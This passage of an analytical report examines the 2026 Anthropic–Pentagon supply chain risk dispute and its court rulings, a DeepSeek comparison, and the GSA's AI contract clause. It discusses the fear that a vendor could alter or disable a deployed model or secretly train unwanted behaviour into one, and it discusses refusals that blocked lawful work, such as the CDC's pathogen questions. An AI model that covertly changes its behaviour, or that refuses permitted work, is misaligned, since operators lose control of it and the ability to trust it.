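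The error probably didn't change the decision on DeepSeek, since the council had several other grounds for a ban. It could have done more damage by making GPT-4o look safe. An agency that read the comparison might have decided not to add its own filter because it thought GPT-4o refused most harmful requests. There is no record that any agency did so.

The DeepSeek case therefore meets only some of the conditions for a coordination failure. It meets the first two because buyers in Montana and Tennessee had to act on findings from bodies that meant different things by safety. The resulting harm is mostly hypothetical. Contractors may have lost the use of a cheap model that they could have run securely, but none has a documented loss. Korean users were harmed when their prompts went to Volcano, but DeepSeek caused that harm by sharing data without their consent, and a common definition of safety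 would not have prevented it.

A shared definition also would not have corrected the figure for GPT-4o, because Cisco and the council both cared about harmful answers. The council needed to know what the percentage measured, and the contractors needed to know whether each verdict applied to the app or the weights, and to which version. With that information, Montana could have banned the app for the reason it gave and decided separately whether contractors could run the weights.

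## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American company that supplied it with AI, a supply chain risk. This came after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. By contrast, American officials distrusted DeepSeek largely because it sent data to China.

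The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California set one aside. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

### From contract to ultimatum

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin sets them out in her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

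Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In its own records, the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required such a term in all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language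 for three months.

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous for the department to use, while using the Act would imply that the department needs it.

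Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Judge Lin dates that order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

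On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic was worried about

Amodei's first reason was reliability. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Judge Lin's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarized the company's position as a claim that Claude "is not ready for safe use" in either role. A safety engineer would recognize this kind of argument, which resembles a manufacturer's warning that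 nobody has tested a crane above a certain load.

The other reason was civil rights. Anthropic thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect them enough. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about people than its user intended, a problem familiar to privacy officers.

As models improve, testing might eventually show that a model is dependable enough for a particular weapon. But the concern about surveillance would grow, because a better model would also be better at surveillance.

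Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was choosing what to sell, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

### What the Pentagon was worried about

The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier forbid uses that the law allowed.

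Michael set out the case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, became hostile in the press, and then questioned a use of Claude during active fighting.

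The evidence for the last two private complaints is thin. Michael says Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander might reasonably take this to mean that he would need a company's permission in the middle of a battle. The question about active fighting came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the job was wrong. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

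Claude's refusals had also caused a real problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but the commercial model couldn't take the CDC's mission into account. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. Nobody at the CDC appears to have thought Anthropic had acted maliciously.

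At the appeals court hearing on May 19, the government put more weight on the future. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon's position, made a similar point after the California ruling. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

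This is a serious concern for any military buyer, because a program office can measure how often a component fails but not how a supplier's views will change. Soon after the announcement, Lawfare, a site about national security law, agreed that Claude raised some worrying questions about vendor reliability, but said the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

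Much depends on what Anthropic could actually do to a model that the Pentagon was already running. The company limits what people do with Claude in three ways:

1. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which includes refusing some requests.
2. On the commercial version, separate software watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker form that records risk scores. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't change what the model does.
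3. The usage policy forbids certain uses. In the military's case this is only a promise in a contract, because Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means to enforce the policy.

Anthropic also gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model changes only when the Pentagon replaces it with a newly trained one, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no evidence against this and eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department).

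The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behavior into a future version of Claude. Testing can't rule that out, but the same is true of any lab's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" AI, and said the difference was trust.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

The Pentagon used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Under the newer law, a company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9.

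| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law for 2011, passed over fears of attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
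| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two to one |

Both laws clearly cover a spy who hides a shut-off command in a military radio, but neither mentions a supplier that openly restricts how its product may be used. The older law's wording fits such a supplier badly, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility. The newer law's terms, "any person" and "manipulate", leave more room for argument.

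### The California ruling

On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under the older law. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, without a trial. She held that the older law targets "covert acts or hacks", and that a company which publicly states its contract terms is doing neither. If a vendor could be treated as an adversary for being stubborn in a negotiation, the law would hardly limit the secretary.

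She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures aren't reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that none were available but didn't discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

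Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's hostility in the press. She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon had prepared its analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract the day after the designation. The government had since discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

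The government admitted that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and did not order it to keep using Claude.

### How the appeals court read "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and considering that the model was simply unpredictable.

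Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law was meant for hostile governments and other bad actors, so it required ill intent. The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the reasoning with page references to the opinion. It went roughly as follows:

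1. The law covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation.
2. The verbs in this list don't add up to a requirement of bad motive or secrecy.
3. "Manipulate" can therefore have a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control".
4. "Deny" can mean simply "to decline to grant or allow".
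5. A company that shapes a model so that it declines some of the military's lawful tasks can fit both verbs. What matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also mentioned a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas.

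Suppose the company that makes the air base's drone classifier trains it to give no label when no gunner is at the controls, to avoid a helicopter being shot down, and tells the base about this. Under MIL-STD-882E, this would be a safety measure built into the design. But under the majority's reading, the company has skillfully arranged how the classifier works and declined to allow something the base might lawfully want. The Pentagon could therefore treat the feature as a supply chain risk, even though the company meant well and disclosed it.

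There are decent arguments for reading the law this way. Congress put the word "maliciously" next to only one verb, though it could have put it before all of them. The phrase "extract data" doesn't specify a motive either. And it makes little difference to a soldier why a system won't work.

But on that reading, the definition alone would cover nearly every AI supplier. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse help with cyberattacks, which a military hacker may lawfully want. OpenAI has therefore also "arranged" for its model to "decline" the request, as has every lab that trains its models to refuse anything. An official still has to judge that the risk to national security is serious.

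### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a post on the law journal blog Notice & Comment.

Her dissent focused on the definition. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, looked at the law's history in Congress, and reached the opposite result. She reasoned that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate", which follows sabotage and malicious tampering, refers to similar acts. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

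Under this reading, the maker of the air base's classifier poses no supply chain risk, because it told the buyer what the product would not do. The base can ask for a different version or buy from someone else. If a foreign agent had secretly added the same behavior, Henderson and the majority would both call it a supply chain risk.

Henderson also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article". The law is written in terms of a risk that someone may act, but if openly enforcing a contract counts as manipulation, officials no longer have to predict anything.

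Judge Lin's reading keeps the usual distinction between safety and security, which is based on intent. Its weakness is that a buyer might need protection from a sincere but unreliable supplier. Ordinary purchasing rules offer some protection, since the Pentagon can turn the supplier down. The government argued that this would not be enough if Claude were hidden inside another contractor's product. Judge Lin answered that purchasing rules already seemed to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo.

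### Why the courts disagreed

The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same history.

Katsas noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which concludes that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Henderson didn't reach the free speech question because she thought the law didn't authorize the designation.

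Judge Lin first noted that the two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. She concluded that the publicity had led to the punishment.

Both accounts fit the dates, because Amodei's final refusal and his public criticism were the same statement. The best evidence for separating them is the government's own explanation, in which Michael listed both the contract terms and the company's conduct in the press, so it is hard to believe that either played no part. Judge Lin's account better explains why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and told private companies to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic. That ban was part of the California case, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion of Claude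 under the 2018 law.

The courts also emphasized different kinds of limits. Judge Lin mostly discussed the contract's limits, which Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to refusals trained into the model, which take effect whatever the contract says. Each court was right about the kind of limit it discussed, but they disagreed about how much to defer to the executive branch. Judge Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model, while the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

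On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any sign of hostility. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

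The case was still open in mid-November, and no settlement had been announced. The government had also appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the court hearing that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though it lost under the older law.

### What it cost

The best-documented harm was to companies that had no say in the dispute. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and has nothing to do with autonomous weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

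Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some members had already used Claude to produce work that went into products they sold to the government, and they had no clear guidance on whether they had to remove it. The associations supported Anthropic and gave few details about individual companies, so the total losses are hard to estimate.

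Anthropic forecast that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and similar customers, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic kept growing in the spring, but Judge Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies also ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's products within days of the president's post. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause projects that used them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

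The harm to military users is harder to establish. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Staff presumably had to rebuild and retest whatever depended on it. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change, which suggests that replacing Claude was a lot of work. But Judge Lin's long account of the facts includes no failed mission, no delayed operation and no estimate of what the change cost. There is also no documented case of Claude's two restrictions stopping a military operation.

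The September ruling may add to contractors' costs. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A company with both civilian and military customers might do so even where the law doesn't require it, because keeping two versions of its software could cost more than dropping one supplier.

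### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his memo is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

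The Pentagon may have tolerated some technical limits from OpenAI, which accepted its terms. If OpenAI's technical layer can block a request, it fits the D.C. Circuit's neutral definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" as closely as Claude's refusals do. The Pentagon would then have accepted from OpenAI roughly what it called a risk in Anthropic's case. It could answer that the two companies had made different promises about who would make the final decision.

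Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and he instructed that every AI contract include "any lawful use." Both facts support the same conclusion, but neither shows exactly what OpenAI or any other lab signed. Whatever their employers agreed to, some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic, filing a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

### Different meanings or a fight over authority?

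One largely correct explanation of the dispute is that the military saw Anthropic's safety measures as a hazard. Anthropic saw its restrictions as a way to keep an unreliable model out of situations where it could kill the wrong people. Michael wrote that the restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The December offer of exceptions by telephone is an even clearer example, because Anthropic meant it as a concession and Michael cited it as a reason for alarm.

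The two sides don't seem to have misunderstood each other's main concerns. They traded drafts for three months. Hegseth called Anthropic's worries understandable, and Amodei acknowledged that the military makes military decisions. Both sides knew which uses the restrictions would rule out and still disagreed, so different meanings of safety probably did not cause the break.

The dispute involved one important factual misunderstanding. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked. Once Anthropic cleared it up in court, the government stopped arguing that the company could switch off Claude in the middle of an operation, but it kept the designation and defended it on other grounds.

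The fight over who decides explains more of the dispute. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude in ways it said it didn't plan to. That makes much more sense if the department wanted to establish that no supplier could tell it what to do than if the dispute was about the safety of a particular weapon. Agreeing on a definition of safety would not have helped. If Anthropic had adopted the military's definition, set out in MIL-STD-882E, it could have listed Claude's unreliability as a hazard and estimated the risk. An official with the right authority could then have accepted that risk, which Anthropic's restriction was meant to prevent.

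Reliability was a more promising subject for compromise than surveillance. The parties could have chosen one weapon, a maximum error rate and a test, and agreed that the restriction would lapse for that weapon if Claude passed. Judge Lin's account of the emails mentions no such proposal. A test would not have settled the argument over surveillance, because Anthropic objected to a use that Claude might perform well. But Michael's email of March 4 suggests that the negotiators could still have found acceptable wording. If so, Hegseth's anger at a public refusal, which Judge Lin thought decisive, may have mattered more than any remaining difference over the terms.

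The contractors' losses are a partial exception. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. That label, whose legal meaning two courts could read in opposite ways, caused part of the extra burden on other companies. If Congress had written that the 2018 law applies only to people who intend harm, the Pentagon would have had a much weaker basis for applying it to Anthropic, and contractors would have had less reason to remove Claude from their products. Hegseth and Amodei would still have disagreed about who should control the model.

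## The US government's AI contract clause

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over one contract, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, was writing a standard AI clause for all its suppliers. It released a draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, a revision on June 17 and a final text around October 1. The final text took effect on October 19.

Tens of billions of dollars a year go through GSA's contracts, and Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, expects the clause to become a template for other agencies. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so calling it "final" is a slight exaggeration. It works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, which would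 require another round of public comment.

### What the March draft protected

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is mostly about data. The government owns whatever its staff put into an AI system and whatever comes out. The supplier may use this data only to perform the contract. It must keep the data separate from other customers' data, must not train models on it, and must delete it when the contract ends. A privacy officer or records manager would recognize nearly all of these duties.

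The draft defines 12 terms, including "data" and "personally identifiable information", but not "safety", which appears only twice. The supplier must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". This use is close to a frontier lab's everyday meaning, since guardrails are the refusals and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. The government may also test the system for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, but "safety" could mean almost anything in that list.

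The draft also gives the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbids the system to refuse a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The same contract would therefore have required a supplier to report weaker guardrails and to remove some of them.

The two duties don't strictly contradict each other, because an agency could reasonably want to choose its own limits and still hear about changes to the rest. But the draft doesn't explain what makes a policy discretionary. Suppose a health agency asks how a virus spreads through a ventilation system. As with Claude, the model's training, a separate filter or the lab's terms could block the answer. Under the draft, suppliers don't have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the trained refusal could probably stay. The lab would have to set aside its terms. The filter is the hard case,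 because a lab would call it a safety guardrail and an agency might call it a discretionary policy.

*Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, warns that safety mechanisms built during training are hard to separate or disable. Four civil society groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), predicted that vendors would have to make their systems answer "regardless of potential risk". Their prediction seems too strong for trained refusals, given the exception for retraining, but fair for filters.

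### Two meanings of bias

The draft's "unbiased AI principles" come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The draft takes its definition of "American AI systems" from M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum on buying AI. It also requires suppliers to provide information for the impact assessments required under a second budget office memorandum, M-25-21.

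The March draft requires AI systems to be truthful and not to favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), civil rights groups focused on a different kind of bias, asking for rules that would keep AI from repeating or amplifying discrimination.

These meanings can conflict over a single change. If the developer of the hypothetical CV-screening tool stopped it from penalizing career gaps, a fairness auditor would say the tool had become less biased against women. An official applying the March draft might call the same change an ideological judgment built into the tool. The draft required the supplier to report any change that materially increased "output bias", but didn't define that term either.

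If the government ended a contract because the supplier had failed to follow the principles, the supplier also had to pay the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service. The draft has no such charge for leaking data or weakening guardrails, although ordinary contract remedies would still apply.

### Three versions

The June draft applied only when a language model would process government data, and it dropped some of the most disputed terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back the license for any lawful purpose and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA also removed the ban on refusals based on discretionary policies. Wiley's later alert, *GSA Releases Final Language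 of AI Contract Clause*, and Will's article describe the October text.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government data | The government owns inputs and outputs; people may review them only where "strictly necessary" | The government still owns both; automated controls keep staff from viewing them in normal operations | Support, security and similar providers get access as far as the contract requires; outputs exclude the supplier's own underlying material |
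| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | A narrower license | The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, as it did in both drafts |
| Refusals by the model | None based on "discretionary policies"; no retraining required | GSA removes the ban | No reported return of the ban; the government can suspend the model at any time |
| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and free of security risks and foreign control | Contractors needn't pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models or open-source components |
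| Incident notice | 72 hours for a confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours for a security incident or any known breach of the clause | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and neutral | The supplier "must ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" to answer factual questions accurately and objectively; most of the neutrality language gone |

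Only some of the changes favored suppliers. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that GSA removed the reference to diversity in June. But GSA also made the principles stricter that month by dropping the phrase "commercial efforts". In October it relaxed the principles but strengthened its power to suspend a model. Both earlier drafts had tied suspension to performance problems the supplier could fix.

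The exception for open models is also narrow. It covers only fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Models whose developers publish only the weights, such as DeepSeek's, don't qualify.

### When nobody may read the prompts

The March draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. The supplier's staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and they had to log and justify each look. Agencies have good reasons to want this, because their prompts may contain tax records, informants' names or unannounced decisions, and every additional reader could leak them. To a privacy officer, a lab employee who reads such a prompt without a strong reason is much like Tom reading about Dana's medical treatment.

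But labs also read customers' conversations to catch misuse. For example, an intruder might steal the password of an engineer at a federal water agency and ask a model to find flaws in the software that controls dams.

1. The lab's automated filter flags the conversation.
2. The filter can't tell whether the user is an intruder or the engineer testing the agency's own defenses, because the questions could be identical.
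3. An analyst at the lab would normally read the conversation, compare it with earlier ones from the same account, and then suspend the account or call the agency.

Under the March draft, the analyst could read the conversation to respond to an incident. The draft used federal information security law's definition of an incident, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of law or security policy. A break-in clearly qualifies, but the analyst may have to read the conversation to discover it. The lab could argue that a suspicion was enough, since the draft also required suppliers to report suspected incidents, but a cautious lawyer might still tell the analyst not to read the conversation.

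TechNet, a trade group of technology companies, warned in its April *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) that the rule could block security work and troubleshooting that require people to read logs. CDT and the other civil society groups said it could hinder routine safety checks and make it harder to catch malfunctioning systems. Their objection carries particular weight because EPIC and EFF campaign for privacy and would normally want fewer people to see the data.

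GSA responded in June with a more detailed rule that was stricter in some respects. According to PilieroMazza, another law firm, suppliers had to process data "without human content review" in normal operations and keep monitoring logs that didn't show the data itself. The lab's analyst might learn from such a log that someone at the water agency had triggered the filter 40 times, but not what the person had asked.

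The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, therefore asked GSA to state whether suppliers could review data for safety, abuse moderation or quality, even when the government told them to (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for permission to use government-related data for security and "abuse prevention", among other purposes.

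According to Will, the final text gives providers of hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This should cover an engineer who fixes a crash, and probably an analyst who investigates a stolen password. It is less clear whether it lets a lab check for an agency employee with a valid login who asks for help making a poison. The lab could argue that this monitoring is part of providing a secure service. The agency could answer that the contract is for a chatbot and that its own investigators handle staff misconduct. Will mentions no explicit permission for misuse monitoring, so the final text doesn't seem to settle the question.

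As a compromise, the filter could send its alerts to the agency, whose own staff would read the conversations. This would keep the data inside the government, but the agency may not have anyone who recognizes a new kind of attack. The lab also wouldn't see attacks on the agency, so if an intruder tried the same method on five companies and one agency, the lab could compare only the attempts on the companies.

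Another October change, the definition of "government usage context", may add to the difficulty. All three versions treat logs and other records as government data if they contain such context, but neither draft defined the phrase. Tillipman argued that even simple counts can reveal what an agency is doing. For instance, an investor who saw a sudden jump in activity at an agency that reviews mergers might infer that a big case is coming. She proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether a set of records together supports a material inference about nonpublic activities. The final definition follows her test closely.

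But Tillipman's examples of revealing records include patterns of refusals, which a lab also studies to find people probing its safeguards. If these patterns count as government data, the lab can't use them to improve its filters for other customers. The better definition helps protect government secrets, but it could leave the lab with less information about misuse.

### Reselling a lab's model

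A hypothetical 20-person company sells an agency a $2 million assistant for searching records. It runs on a frontier lab's model, which the company rents under the lab's standard terms. Under the March draft, the company would have had to promise that:

1. The agency could use the model for any lawful purpose, even one that the lab's terms forbid.
2. The model would not refuse work because of the lab's discretionary policies.
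3. The lab's staff would follow the "eyes off" rule.
4. No part of the system came from a foreign developer.
5. The agency would hear within seven days of the company identifying a change that weakened guardrails.
6. The company would make commercial efforts to keep the model truthful and neutral, and pay to remove the system if the government ended the contract over a failure to do so.

The company controls almost none of this. It can't give the agency rights it doesn't have, and it can't switch off the lab's filters. The draft clause was supposed to override the lab's terms, but the lab had not signed the government contract. The company would have had to break one of its two contracts or persuade the lab to change its terms for a very small customer.

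The final version requires less of the company. The company must make its best efforts to vet the lab, pass the relevant parts of the clause on to the lab, and make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately. It must report a material violation within 72 hours. If the government ends the contract for cause, the company's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the order. If removal cost $800,000 on a $2 million order, the company would owe at most $500,000. Under the March draft, it would have owed the full $800,000, provided the costs were reasonable.

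Some of the earlier problems remain. The company can show compliance with a signed statement from the lab, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that large providers don't negotiate their terms or write such statements for individual contracts. The company must also still report weaker guardrails within seven days, although it may learn of a change only from the lab's release notes, if the lab publishes any.

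Even with good release notes, the company might not know what to report. If the lab announces that its new version refuses fewer harmless chemistry questions, the lab would probably call the guardrail better calibrated, while a cautious contracting officer might call it weaker. The company would be wise to report the change, but if every supplier does the same, agencies will receive many notices about changes that don't matter.

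### What the comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many about who should be responsible for a model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to imposing duties on people who publish an open model and never see any government data.

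GSA largely adopted Nvidia's proposed principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". In the final text, the clause applies to a subcontractor only if it handles government data, so it covers a lab that hosts the small company's model but not a developer who only published the weights. GSA also dropped the four roles that the June draft had assigned to companies in the supply chain. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that GSA had based these roles on categories in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Using common terms had not settled the dispute, because companies objected to the duties attached to each role.

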